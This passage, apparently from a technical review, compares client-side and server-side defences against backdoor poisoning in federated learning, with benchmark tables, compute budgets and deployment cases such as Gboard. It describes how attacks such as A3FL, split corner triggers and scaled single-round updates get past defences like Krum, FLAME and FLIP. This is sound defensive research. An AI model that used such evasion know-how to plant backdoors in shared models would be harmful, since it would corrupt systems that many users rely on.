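The paper reports average attack success rates below 2.5% across image types, but the rate for paintings was 6.4%. The averages are still about as low as they could be, because a model trained by plain averaging without any attack gave the target answer to 0.9% of triggered digits and 2.7% of triggered PACS images through ordinary mistakes.

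Most of this protection follows from the design, since a malicious client cannot corrupt a classifier it has no access to. A client that trained alone would have the same protection, so the reason to use DoBlock is its higher accuracy. The main comparisons include only federated methods and don't show how much of that accuracy comes from the shared infuser. Like SPFL, DoBlock produces no single clean classifier to distribute to new users.

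The infuser may be able to carry a backdoor, although Tan and colleagues argue that it cannot because it handles style and not labels. Clients train the infuser partly on whether the classifier gets the label right, and its output is the same size as an image. A malicious client could try to train it to respond to a white square by adding features that most classifiers associate with the target class. All eight attacks in the tests came from work on ordinary federated learning, and none was designed to exploit the infuser.

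## Which side protects better when both face the same attacks?

Most of the evidence for client-side defences comes from the people who designed them, who also chose the attacks and set up the server-side rules used for comparison. Tests by researchers who designed none of the defences would be more convincing, but few compare client-side and server-side defences directly, and some that seem to do so include no client-side defence.

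Huang and colleagues compared their method with four groups of rivals, including a "client side" group whose only member is CRFL. CRFL clips the model, adds random noise and takes a vote among several noisy copies on each input. It doesn't change how clients train, and Dao and colleagues class it as a repair of the combined model. On CIFAR-10, with a fixed patch as the trigger and three of ten clients malicious, the backdoor failed 53.0% of the time under CRFL, 41.2% with no defence and 90.2% under DnC, a server rule that removes outliers. Clean accuracy was 58.9%, 64.1% and 60.0% respectively. These results give some evidence on how noise compares with filtering, but they don't cover FL-WBC, LeadFL or FLIP.

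The A3FL paper by Zhang and colleagues covers plain averaging and twelve defences, but it also omits those three. BackFed's software includes one client-side defence, but its published tables have no row for it. Of the nineteen attack studies that Lian and colleagues catalogued, one tested its attack against FLIP, in a federation without a central server. The catalogue names no client-side defence for the others, though one of them tested fifteen defences that the catalogue does not list individually.

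### One table with both sides in it

Yan and colleagues ran the most useful outside test, comparing FLIP with five server rules while presenting their own defence, FedBAP. They had a motive to make every rival look weak, but no obvious motive to favour either FLIP or the server rules. Ten of their 100 clients were malicious, the server drew ten clients per round, and client data was uneven.

The table shows average attack success on CIFAR-10 over the last 20 of 200 rounds, in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. The last column gives the highest of each defence's averages from six tests with static triggers. The tests used the fixed patch and LP, each with two networks on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

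| Defence | Fixed patch | LP | A3FL | Worst of six static-trigger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 (85.8) | 91.3 (75.0) | 100.0 (86.2) | 98.5 |
| Krum | 1.3 (44.0) | 94.0 (64.4) | 10.4 (45.1) | 94.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 56.1 (78.8) | 20.5 (71.3) | 99.7 (79.4) | 91.4 |
| FLTrust | 88.6 (77.9) | 29.3 (67.7) | 100.0 (78.6) | 88.6 |
| RLR | 70.3 (79.6) | 3.6 (65.6) | 97.6 (78.9) | 93.0 |
| FLAME | 93.4 (78.0) | 95.6 (68.8) | 100.0 (79.5) | 95.6 |
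| FLIP | 4.4 (86.0) | 8.6 (74.7) | 100.0 (85.8) | 8.6 |

In five of the six tests with static triggers, at least one server rule had a lower attack success rate than FLIP. But the best defence varied between tests, and each of the five rules failed badly in at least one, whereas FLIP's average attack success rate never exceeded 8.6%. An operator who had to choose a defence before knowing the attack would therefore have done better with FLIP. Its averages include some bad rounds, such as one on CIFAR-100 in which the fixed patch succeeded 82.5% of the time.

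In each of the nine tests, FLIP's clean accuracy was also 3.4 to 9.1 points higher than the most accurate server rule's. I would not put much weight on that gap, because Yan's team trained for only 200 rounds. In the A3FL paper, a similar federation trained for 2,000 rounds, and RLR reached 92.2% against 92.3% for plain averaging. Krum reached 84.6%, compared with about 44% in Yan's tests. Much of the server rules' apparent loss of accuracy may therefore be due to slow learning. More rounds do not restore accuracy for every rule, though, since the median still scored only 65.6%.

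The table also contains some apparent copying errors. In four places, the peak attack success rate is identical to the clean accuracy to two decimal places, and in one of these the average is higher than the peak, which is impossible. The averages look sounder and partly agree with BackFed, where Krum also held back the fixed patch and FLAME also failed. The results differ for RLR, where the patch's success rate was 11.3% in BackFed and 70.3% here.

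### Why the designers' own results cannot be ranked

There is little outside evidence, and the figures from each defence's own paper cannot be compared with each other, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Defence | Malicious clients | What they plant | What the test measures | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL-WBC | 5 of 10 in an attacked round, with a 10% chance of attack per round | False labels for one or ten chosen images | Rounds until the model recovers | Half the updates are malicious, so the median has no honest majority |
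| LeadFL | Numbers vary sharply between rounds | Triggers such as a nine-pixel pattern | Backdoor accuracy | A server rule runs at the same time |
| FLIP | 4 of 10 in every round | Fixed patch | Attack success rate | The model may reject inputs |
| Local noise | 1 in every round | A white pixel, or red cars | Attack success rate | In the first experiments, attackers add the noise too |
| Patching at the end | 40% of clients | Fixed triggers | Attack success after the final patch | No protection during training |
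| SPFL | Up to 9 of 10 | Artificial triggers | Attack success on clients' personal models | The shared model stays backdoored |
| FedBAP | 10 of 100, about 1 per round | Fixed and optimised patches | Average over the last 20 rounds | Designers adjust its strength to the attack when attackers are numerous |
| Server rules in BackFed | 10 of 100, about 1 per round | Fixed, rare-input and optimised triggers | Average over the last 30 rounds | The attacker does not know the rule |
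| Server rules in *Hammer and Anvil* | 1 to 8 of 20 | A backdoor adapted to the rule | Number of attackers needed for 50% success | The attacker sees every honest update |

FL-WBC's recovery in one round cannot be converted into an attack success rate comparable with FLIP's 22.9%. If the attacker returns in every round, the model never gets the clean round it needs to recover. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, put the two kinds of defence in one table but had to leave FL-WBC's attack success rate blank.

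The same survey lists FLAME at 0%. Other researchers later measured 84.2% in BackFed and 93.4% in Yan's tests, both with a plain patch on CIFAR-10. A gap this large is a reason to distrust designers' own figures for both client-side and server-side defences. It need not mean that anyone cheated. *DROP* notes that the FLAME and Multi-Krum papers give few details of how clients trained, so anyone repeating the tests has to guess settings that can decide the outcome.

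Zhang and colleagues, who designed FLIP, had to reimplement all nine server-side defences they compared it with. In their tests, honest clients trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and malicious ones at 0.05, with five passes over the data per round in a continuous attack and ten in a single-shot attack. Clients in Yan's tests made two passes. Because more passes and higher honest learning rates weaken backdoors on their own, even FLIP's two sets of results are not directly comparable.

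Dao's team found other differences that are easy to miss. Some attackers share one dataset while others each hold their own, which changes how long a backdoor lasts. Many attacks add the trigger after the software has rescaled the image, although a real attacker can only change the original image. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

### Enlarged updates in a single round

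Server-side rules have the better record against the same attacks. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 test, norm clipping and RLR held the single-shot attack to a 0.0% success rate, and on handwriting, six of seven rules held it below 1%. The choice of rule matters, because the attack succeeded every time against FoolsGold on both datasets, and Krum failed on CIFAR-10.

The best support for this conclusion comes from FLIP, even though the paper proposes client-side hardening. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, most of the server rules beat hardening alone against this attack.

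These figures exclude rounds in which half the updates are malicious. FL-WBC can still help in those rounds after the median has failed, so a client-side defence is worth keeping as a backup. This doesn't show that it protects better than limiting the size of updates in ordinary conditions.

A backdoor may also persist after the attack stops. BackFed includes two text models, one that predicts the next word in Reddit comments and one that classifies tweets as positive or negative. Attackers sent enlarged updates for 200 rounds and then stopped. After 200 more rounds of honest training, the attack success rate was still above 95%. Whether FL-WBC or LeadFL would have removed these backdoors faster is unknown.

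### Static triggers, round after round

Client-side hardening seems to do better than server rules against a fixed trigger when the attacker keeps returning. FLIP's team and Yan's had different motives but found much the same pattern on CIFAR-10. In both teams' tests, Krum was the only server rule that could match FLIP against the fixed patch, and Krum's clean accuracy was in the low forties.

The pattern also fits the theory of Fenaux and colleagues if hardening counts as removal, as their server-side retraining does. Hardening should then have its largest advantage over server rules when malicious updates are of ordinary size, as in a continuous attack.

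This result applies to hardening, not to client-side defences in general. FL-WBC gradually failed against returning attackers in tests by SPFL's designers, who had no stake in its success. LeadFL's own results all come from using it together with a server-side rule.

Studies disagree on how well noise protects against backdoors. In experiments by Naseri and colleagues, local differential privacy cut attack success to 10% but lowered accuracy on handwriting by 30 points. Tusar and Sazid tested DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds noise to them during training, on network traffic. At privacy levels from ε = 0.3 to 16, it reduced accuracy only slightly and did not stop the backdoor. They ran each test six times and kept the server's trusted data separate from the clients' data, which many earlier tests of trust-based defences had not done. The results may conflict because noise too weak to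 disturb the ordinary task is also too weak to disturb a strong trigger. If so, noise protects the model mainly by reducing its performance on all tasks, including the ordinary one.

### Optimised triggers

Neither side protects dependably. In Yan's three tests against A3FL, the client-side defence FLIP failed completely every time. Krum, on the server side, held the attack success rate to 10.4%, 31.9% and 1.3%, but with clean accuracy of only 45.1%, 36.1% and 26.6%. FLAME, also on the server side, failed every time on CIFAR-10 but held the attack to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, with 48.2% clean accuracy. That success would have been hard to predict from FLAME's design, and I doubt it would hold under other settings.

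Krum's low averages may also be partly due to luck. When Zhang and colleagues followed A3FL round by round, Krum selected a malicious client only twice in 100 rounds, but that was enough for attack success to soon reach 100% and for the backdoor to last. An average over 20 rounds can be low simply because Krum has not yet selected a malicious update.

The number of attackers hardly matters once the trigger is good enough. In the A3FL paper, a single malicious client out of 100 reached 99.75% attack success against norm clipping, while none of the four older attacks exceeded 13.9%. This figure is suspect because fixing the bug that Dao's team found in the official A3FL code weakened the attack considerably. If Yan's team used the same code, the bug may also have made FLIP's failure look worse. But the repaired A3FL still reached 96.9% under plain averaging in BackFed, so the bug is unlikely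 to be the whole explanation.

A3FL's preparation against hardening helps only modestly. A thousand rounds after the attack, the backdoor still worked 84.7% of the time with this preparation and 69.0% without it. The clients in that experiment did not run FLIP, but the result suggests that hardening would have trouble with any well-optimised trigger, not just one designed to resist it.

FedBAP was the only defence to keep A3FL's attack success rate below 3% in all three tests, and it didn't lose clean accuracy. The results show that client-side training can stop an optimised trigger, but not how often it would, because they come from the paper that introduced FedBAP and cover a patch that stays in one place.

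### Attackers who know the defence

A direct comparison would be misleading because the server rules faced a far stronger attacker. The attackers in FLIP kept their original trigger, whereas the attacker that defeated Krum in *Hammer and Anvil* saw every honest update before sending its own.

Lian's experiments give a hint of how hard it would be to design an equally good attack on hardening. They used a trigger split into four pieces, with one in each corner of the image. Aggregation rules filtered these updates about as well as updates carrying the whole trigger. But after repair based on Neural Cleanse, the trigger search that FLIP builds on, attack success was 23 points higher for the split trigger than for the whole one.

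This is probably because a model trained on pieces learns several triggers instead of one. In the median case, a single piece worked 86% as well as the full trigger on a model trained on pieces, but only 19% as well on a model trained on the whole trigger. A client that finds and neutralises one piece may therefore leave the others working. The repair in Lian's test ran once, at the server, whereas FLIP's clients search again in every round, so they might find the remaining pieces in time. This attack would be easy to try, and until someone does, the claim that hardening resists informed attackers rests on a fairly weak test.

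### An experiment that would settle it

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who built the FLPoison benchmark, complain that researchers mostly test defences in isolation and with inconsistent settings. The remedy is to vary the server rule and the client training independently in one experiment. I would test all 15 combinations of three server rules (plain averaging, norm clipping and Multi-Krum) and five kinds of client training (common settings, the settings that Lachnit and Karame recommend, FL-WBC, LeadFL and FLIP).

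The comparison would be fair only under these conditions:

- **The same federation.** Each run starts from the same clean model, with the same split of the data and the same order of client selection, as in Lian's paired runs. Training lasts long enough for slow rules such as Krum to catch up.
- **The same attacker budget.** It is not enough to match the number of malicious clients. In Lian's tests, one attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers. The test should match the number of malicious updates, the poisoned examples behind them and their weight in the average. Malicious clients do not run the defence.
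- **The same effort at tuning.** On small networks, Lian's split trigger trailed the whole one by up to 56.1 points when attackers made two passes over their data. Once each version could use its best number of passes, the gap disappeared. Every defence and every attack should get the same number of trial runs, and the researchers should fix all settings before the final runs.
- **Four attacks.** These are a single-shot attack, a continuous fixed patch, A3FL with its code repaired, and an attack designed against the particular combination. For FLIP, the last could start with a trigger in four corners. For a server rule, it could use the attacker from *Hammer and Anvil*.
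- **Separate results.** Researchers should report average and peak attack success, the backdoor's lifespan, clean accuracy and the share of inputs rejected. They should measure them on the shared model, and also measure how often the trigger works before any poisoning.

Combining these results into one score can be misleading. Huang's team averaged accuracy on clean images with the rate at which the backdoor failed. On clothing images, a model trained with a trimmed-median rule scored 55 because the backdoor failed every time, even though its 10% accuracy was no better than guessing. The undefended model scored 43.7, although it classified 87% of clean images correctly.

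Each combination also needs several repetitions. In Lian's runs, some attacks either took hold or failed entirely depending on the random starting conditions. An average success rate of 50% could therefore mean that a backdoor works on half the attempts in every run or on every attempt in half the runs, and an operator would want to know which.

With three image datasets and five repetitions, the design requires 15 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 900 runs, not counting tuning. Lian's team completed a study of 875 runs. Testing on text would require a separate experiment, because FLIP's trigger search works only on images.

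The first comparison to make would be between FLIP and ordinary training with the recommended settings, both under norm clipping. If they protected equally well, most of the benefit now credited to hardening would be due to the learning rate and the number of passes. Using FLIP on the clients would be justified if it still did clearly better against the fixed patch and the corner trigger.

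## What does each defence cost, and who pays?

A defence can use computing time on the server, use computing time and memory on the clients, and make every round take longer. It can also lower the model's accuracy on clean inputs. The operator pays for the server, while phone owners or hospitals supply the computing time and memory for local training. Lower accuracy affects everyone who uses the model, even if nobody ever attacks it.

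### How the server's work grows

To take a plain average of the updates from the m clients in a round, the server adds up m numbers for each of the model's d weights, so its work grows with m·d. Krum measures the distance between every pair of updates. Thirty clients make 30·29/2 = 435 pairs and sixty make 1,770, so doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples the work.

| Rule | Server's work grows with | Updates the server has to keep until all have arrived |
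|---|---|---|
| Mean, norm clipping | m·d | None, only a running total |
| Median, trimmed mean | d·m·log m, if the server sorts the values for each weight | All |
| Geometric median | m·d, repeated over several passes | All |
| Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME's clustering | m²·d | All |
| Trigger search on every returned model | m · number of classes · cost of one search | None |

These formulas do not predict which rule is faster with few clients. In the tests in *FedGrad* (2023), the geometric median took about seven times as long as Krum, presumably because it makes repeated passes. In BackFed, the geometric median was slightly faster than Krum.

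### Seconds and accuracy in BackFed

Dao and colleagues timed eight rules on FEMNIST, with 30 clients per round and a small network. They also trained a model from scratch under each rule, without an attacker, to measure the loss of clean accuracy. The last two columns show how well each rule protects the model, measured by the success rate of the fixed patch on handwriting.

| Rule | Aggregation time (s) | Clean accuracy (%) | Continuous attack (%) | Single-shot attack (%) |
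|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.35 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 87.6 |
| Norm clipping | 0.40 | 73.3 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.36 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 0.5 |
| Geometric median | 0.39 | 68.9 | 99.4 | 0.5 |
| Krum | 0.44 | 68.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.33 | 54.1 | 26.4 | 0.7 |
| RLR | 0.37 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FoolsGold | 0.58 | 10.2 | 98.3 | 100.0 |

The times are too close to favour any rule, but the accuracy figures differ enough to matter. Norm clipping stops the single-shot attack and reduces accuracy by 1.5 points, the best trade-off in the table if the operator is worried only about that attack. The trimmed mean reduces accuracy by 4 points and makes the continuous attack more successful. Krum is the only rule that held both attacks below 1% and still classified most characters correctly, though an attacker who knows the rule can beat it.

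An operator may be able to avoid part of the accuracy loss by switching from plain averaging to a defensive rule late in training. In BackFed's attack tests, each defence started from a model already trained with plain averaging. But switching late leaves the earlier rounds undefended.

Screening rules generally reduce accuracy less. Five of the six in the benchmark kept it between 70.7% and 74.1%, compared with 74% to 75% for undefended models. The sixth, BackdoorIndicator, lowered it to 61.3%.

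### Some server defences are slow

Defences that examine each returned model can take far longer than those that only compare updates. *MARS* (2025) reports times for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 20 clients per round. Plain averaging took 2.07 seconds per round and FLAME under 7, but DeepSight took 101.69.

Searching every model for triggers is slower still. In *DeTrigger*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) timed several defences with 50 clients on a server with a desktop graphics card. Their method, which uses the model's gradients to find likely triggers, took about 0.71 seconds per round, and median aggregation took about 0.16 seconds. Neural Cleanse took 251 times as long as their method, or about three minutes for all 50 models and 3.6 seconds for each. A server that searched only the combined model could therefore finish quickly, provided it had clean images to search with.

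How long a defence takes also depends on the data. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024) describes a server defence that was about as fast as competing defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a traffic-sign dataset with larger images and more classes, it took five times as long.

In Tusar and Sazid's network-intrusion tests, a full training run with plain averaging took a mean of 258 seconds. The server defences' own computation added at most 9.8 seconds, which is under 4% and less than the normal variation between runs. The share could be larger in a real federation, where clients train at the same time. Simulations often train clients one after another on the same machine, which makes training take longer but doesn't change the server's work.

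### What clients have to run

FL-WBC probably adds the least overhead of the main client-side defences. Sun and colleagues say its only overhead is storing two earlier copies of the weights. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million four-byte weights, the copies take roughly 90 megabytes. The client also has to draw a random number for every weight in every batch, but this should take little time compared with computing the gradient.

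LeadFL, by Zhu and colleagues, penalises the Hessian. Exact calculations with second derivatives typically take one or two times as long as computing the gradient, so a client that made them at every step might take two to three times as long to train. Estimating the curvature from successive steps, as FL-WBC does, would take less computation.

FLIP adds two kinds of work. One is hardening, which by itself roughly doubles the training, because Zhang and colleagues add 64 stamped images to each ordinary batch of 64.

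The client also has to run an optimisation for each class pair it chooses. Each optimisation step sends images forward and backward through the network, which takes nearly as much computation as a training step. A client with 500 images makes about 40 training steps in a round of five passes. If one optimisation took 100 steps (an invented figure), a single class pair would need more than twice as much computation as all of the round's ordinary training.

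FLIP's stored table of class distances saves work only for clients that the server selects again. A phone that takes part once does the computationally heavy first search and never uses the table. The end-of-training patching by Molina-Coronado avoids most of the extra training on stamped images, but clients still search for triggers in every round.

FedBAP requires by far the most computation of the defences for which it can be worked out from published settings. When the defence starts, every client makes 100 passes over its data for each possible target class, then another 100 to find its pattern. This comes to 1,100 passes with ten classes and 10,100 with 100 classes. In the main experiments by Yan and colleagues, an undefended client would make about 40 passes in total, two in each of the roughly 20 rounds (out of 200) it joins. The ten-class search alone therefore takes about 27 times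 as many passes as all of the client's ordinary training, although each search pass takes somewhat less computation than a training pass because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The search also needs every client to be available at the same time, which is realistic for ten hospitals but not for millions of phones. Fewer passes might work nearly as well, but the paper does not test this.

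Other client-side methods need much less computation. In *ProtegoFed*, filtering the data once took about 13 seconds, or around 1% of the training time. The full run of 100 rounds finished sooner than plain averaging because clients had fewer examples to train on. Clients with no poisoned data would save less. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports that local training with its defence, FedDAB, takes only slightly longer than with plain averaging.

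Sun's and Yan's teams ran their experiments on powerful graphics cards. Neither team reports how long its defence takes to run on a client, and FLIP doesn't either. Measurements on phones and small edge devices would be more useful to an operator than another accuracy table.

### A worked budget

Suppose 30 clients train in each of 2,000 rounds, and each client needs 60 seconds per round to make two passes over its data. Ordinary training then takes 30 · 60 · 2,000 seconds, or 1,000 device-hours. The clients train at the same time, so the server waits 60 · 2,000 seconds, or about 33 hours.

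The table shows what different defences would add. The server times come from the tests above, and the FedBAP rows assume ten classes.

| Defence | Extra time | Extra waiting in total | Extra client work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, at BackFed's speed | 0.09 s per round | 3 minutes | None |
| DeepSight, as timed in *MARS* | 99.6 s per round | 55 hours | None |
| Any defence that doubles local training | 60 s per round | 33 hours | 1,000 device-hours |
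| Lachnit and Karame's recommended settings | 240 s per round, but a third fewer rounds | 78 hours | 2,300 device-hours |
| FedBAP's hardening, from halfway | 300 s per round for 1,000 rounds | 83 hours | 2,500 device-hours |
| FedBAP's search | 33,000 s, once | 9 hours | 9 device-hours for every client in the federation |

The figure in the last row looks modest because it is for a single client. Across 3,550 clients, as in FEMNIST, the search would take about 32,500 device-hours, more than 30 times the total for ordinary training.

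Krum's three minutes don't include the client training it wastes. Krum keeps only one update out of 30, so the server discards the work from about 967 of the 1,000 device-hours that clients spend on training, whereas norm clipping uses every update.

A server-side rule that slows learning also makes more work for clients. If the model needs 3,000 rounds instead of 2,000 to reach the same accuracy, clients use another 500 device-hours and the server waits another 17 hours, even if aggregation itself is fast.

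Electricity is a minor cost for most of these defences. If a phone draws 4 watts while training, 1,000 device-hours use 4 kilowatt-hours in total. An extra minute of training uses less than half a per cent of a 15-watt-hour battery, but FedBAP's nine-hour search would use more than two full batteries.

The budget also leaves out communication, which can take longer than training. The experiments in *Federated Learning in the Wild* (2025) took between 4,500 and 5,500 seconds, most of which was spent coordinating clients, sending data and synchronising them. FedProx's extra training term made little difference to the total time. When such delays take up most of a round, doubling the local training lengthens the round by much less than half.

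### Larger models and more clients

A larger model slows training and aggregation in roughly the same proportion, so its size alone does not favour either side in computing time. Memory is a bigger problem. An update with a billion four-byte weights takes up 4 gigabytes. A server that averages 30 updates can add each one to a running total as it arrives, but a server that runs Krum has to keep all 30, which take up 120 gigabytes. FL-WBC's two extra copies would take 8 gigabytes on every client, and an operator cannot add memory to other people's phones as it can to a server.

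Krum becomes less attractive as more clients take part in each round. A client-side defence that doubles a 60-second training time adds 60 seconds to the round whether there are 30 clients or 3,000, while Krum's extra time grows with the number of pairs of clients. At BackFed's speed, it would reach 60 seconds with about 760 clients.

Krum could add 60 seconds per round with only about 50 clients, judging by the speed reported in *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024). There, Krum added more than 15 minutes per round with 200 clients, while the paper's own defence added one minute. At BackFed's speed, Krum would add only about four seconds with 200 clients, so most of the difference must come from model size, hardware or code.

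With 6,500 phones per round, as in the Gboard example, Krum would have to compare 21 million pairs of updates. Even at BackFed's speed, this would add more than an hour to every round. Doubling local training would add a minute of waiting, but it would also use another 108 device-hours per round on people's phones. An operator who looks only at the waiting time will choose the client-side defence, because most of its burden falls on the phones' owners.

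### Slow clients

The budget assumes that all clients are equally fast. In practice, the server has to wait for the slowest client or set a deadline and go on without those that miss it, and a heavier client-side defence makes more clients late.

Suppose the server invites 100 phones and sets a deadline of 120 seconds. Ten phones are malicious. Of the 90 honest ones, 54 need 40 seconds to train, 27 need 80 seconds and 9 need 110 seconds, so everyone finishes in time. A defence that doubles training time raises these times to 80, 160 and 220 seconds, and only the 54 fastest honest phones finish. The attackers skip the defence and are never late, so their share of the updates rises from 10% to 10/64, or about 16%.

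The operator could extend the deadline to 220 seconds, but this would add 110 seconds to each round, or 61 hours over 2,000 rounds. It would also give attackers more time. Dao and colleagues point out that the IBA attack keeps training its trigger generator until it works well enough, and that a short deadline might not leave enough time for this.

It may be better to let slow phones train without the defence than to exclude them. In the simple model used earlier for partial adoption, the final trace depends only on the ratio of attackers to defended clients. That ratio is 10 to 54 whether the 36 slow phones drop out or train normally, so excluding them loses their data without adding protection.

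Losing data from slow phones matters most if their owners' data is unusual, for example because cheaper phones are common in a region with its own language. The papers on FL-WBC, FLIP and FedBAP do not measure whether their defences make these people less likely to participate.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much such a loss could matter, although it concerns malicious clients rather than slow ones. Five honest and five malicious clients trained a model on handwritten digits, and only the malicious clients had examples of 7, 8 and 9. Under plain averaging, the model classified these three digits correctly 90.1% of the time. When the server excluded exactly the five malicious clients, that accuracy fell to 37.5%. A deadline could do similar damage if it excluded the only honest clients with certain data, and average accuracy might barely fall if few test images came from those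 clients. An operator who adopts a heavy client-side defence should therefore record which kinds of device miss the deadline and measure accuracy separately for their users.

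## Which deployment conditions decide the choice?

A defence that does well in tests can still be unusable in a particular deployment if the server can't read the updates or the clients can't run the defence. Seven conditions mostly decide the choice. An operator usually knows all of them except the share of participants that could be malicious, for which published estimates range from 0.01% to 10%.

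### What the server can see, and what it can test on

Secure aggregation rules out the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME and similar methods. The operator can still change how clients train, have them prove that their updates are small, let them vote on the combined model, or repair that model.

Many operators have never faced this conflict. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms and simulators. Of the nine from companies, five had no secure aggregation, though three of those five offered other kinds of encryption. Only three of the 14 included a robust rule such as Krum. Most operators would therefore have to add any defence themselves, whether it runs on the client or the server.

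A server without clean data can't use FLTrust, retrain the combined model or search it for triggers. Hardening avoids the problem because clients use their own data.

Artificial data might also help. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google pre-trains Gboard's smaller models on chat-like text written by language models. The text contains nothing that users typed, and staff can inspect it before use. Pre-training on it gave next-word accuracy 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than pre-training on ordinary web text. But further training on users' own text was critical before launch. Retraining on artificial text to remove a backdoor might therefore also remove some of what the model had learned from users.

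### Who controls the clients' software

If attackers can replace the training program, the operator can't rely on clipping, noise or data filters that run only on the client. Trusted hardware can change this, but many phones and sensors lack it. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, which can run clients inside protected parts of Intel processors and check their code before accepting an update.

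Control also matters when every client is honest. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) describes a system used by BloodCounts!, an international consortium for blood research. Some of its sites allow only outgoing connections or restrict software installation, and every study needs approvals that expire. A client-side defence might need separate approval at each hospital, and perhaps again whenever its settings change, whereas the operator can change a server rule in one place.

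### How many participants could be malicious?

Most tests give the attacker 10% to 50% of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that this is far too high for large production systems. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only supply false data, and at 0.01% for those who break into devices and manipulate the updates. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew such systems well but were also judging their employer's technology.

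The estimate rests mainly on cost. At about $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar's team points out that people with such access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. This is a good argument about criminals, but a government that wanted to influence a keyboard's suggestions might accept the cost.

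At these shares, attacks on norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by at most about one point. The results for plain averaging are less clear. For manipulated updates on handwriting, the paper reports a loss of ten points in its introduction but about two in its results section.

All these attacks were designed to make the whole model worse, and honest updates counteract that more strongly than they counteract a backdoor. The experiments therefore don't show that 0.01% of clients is too few to plant a backdoor.

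They also drew only 25 to 50 clients per round. With 0.01% of clients malicious, at most about one round in 200 would include an attacker. Gboard draws 6,500 phones per round, so nearly half of its rounds would include one. Each phone has a much smaller share of the average, but this protects the model only if something limits the size of each phone's update.

Attackers can also raise their share of participants by keeping their devices available. In one training run on Gboard's older system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and phones that were available more often were more likely to contribute. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of the available phones (3,550) and all of them contributed, they would make up 0.04% of the participants, four times their share of the available phones.

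Later work gives higher estimates for some systems. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish real devices that an attacker has taken over from fake clients that the attacker has created. They expect less than 1% of clients to be compromised in well-protected apps, but more than 10% to be fake where registration is easy.

Assuming that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the right software and data, taking over 10% of a federation of 1,000 clients would cost $10,000. Adding enough fake clients to reach the same share would cost $112. With norm clipping on CIFAR-10, the fake clients lowered accuracy to 52.5% and hijacked real clients lowered it to 41.7%. An attacker who took over five real clients and used their data to generate images for 106 fake ones lowered it to 44.8%, for $500. An operator can therefore make an attack considerably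 more expensive by making fake clients hard to register.

FLIP's main tests had four malicious clients in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server draws ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be nearly sure of having at least four in a round. They consider it realistic for an attacker to control 1% to 10% of clients.

They also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance for one particular client. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients would have at least one taking part in each of the five rounds about 13% of the time.

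Backdoors became less reliable in tests where clients had uneven data, different computing power and unreliable connections. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, three of the attacks did much worse than under ideal conditions, but the edge-case attack still worked consistently. Several attacks also remained strong on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. The server used plain averaging, so these results don't measure how well any defence works.

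Two other studies measured only the loss of accuracy, so they offer little evidence about backdoors. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats false data from up to 5% of clients as a practical attack and finds that it does almost no harm. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients, 1% to 30% of them malicious, and accuracy fell further as the malicious share grew.

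A low share of malicious clients does not guarantee safety. *DOPA* (2025) reports backdoor success rates of 70% to 100% in most scenarios with a single malicious client that took part only occasionally.

*Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* points out that random selection can also give attackers the majority in some rounds when a large share of clients is malicious. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten, this happens in about 15% of rounds. With ten malicious clients, it happens about once in 30,000 rounds, so few operators would need to worry about it.

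I would plan for an attacker who controls 0.1% of clients in a phone app with good protection against fake accounts, at least 10% where devices are easy to hijack or imitate, and one whole organisation in a consortium.

### What clients can run, and how often they return

FLIP and FedBAP need too much computation for weak devices. They also need several labelled examples of each class, which a camera fixed on one junction may not have. FL-WBC and stronger weight decay use only the data the client already trains on.

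FLDetector and SPFL work only if the same clients keep returning. Gboard's older system let a phone contribute at most once every six days. In one run of 5,000 rounds, at least 561 rounds passed between any two contributions from the same phone. Gaps this long rule out both defences, but they also limit how often a compromised phone can attack.

Hospitals can take part in every round, so the server can build up a history for each one.

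### How much clients' data differs

Very uneven data rules out Krum in most cases, because Krum selects one client's update, which can't represent the others. With 1,000 clients, uneven CIFAR-10 data and no attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 46.9% accuracy under Krum, compared with 86.6% under plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean. The median reached 84.2%, but it lost about 21 points on handwriting data in BackFed, so operators should test a rule on their own data first.

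Uneven data can weaken hardening too, because clients can harden the model only for classes they have images of.

### Case one: a phone keyboard

Google has used secure aggregation to train Gboard's language models, according to *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024). Xu and Zhang report that by 2025 all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had differential privacy.

Secure aggregation, infrequent participation and text data together rule out most defences. The main options left are a limit on the size of each update and training settings that make backdoors fade faster.

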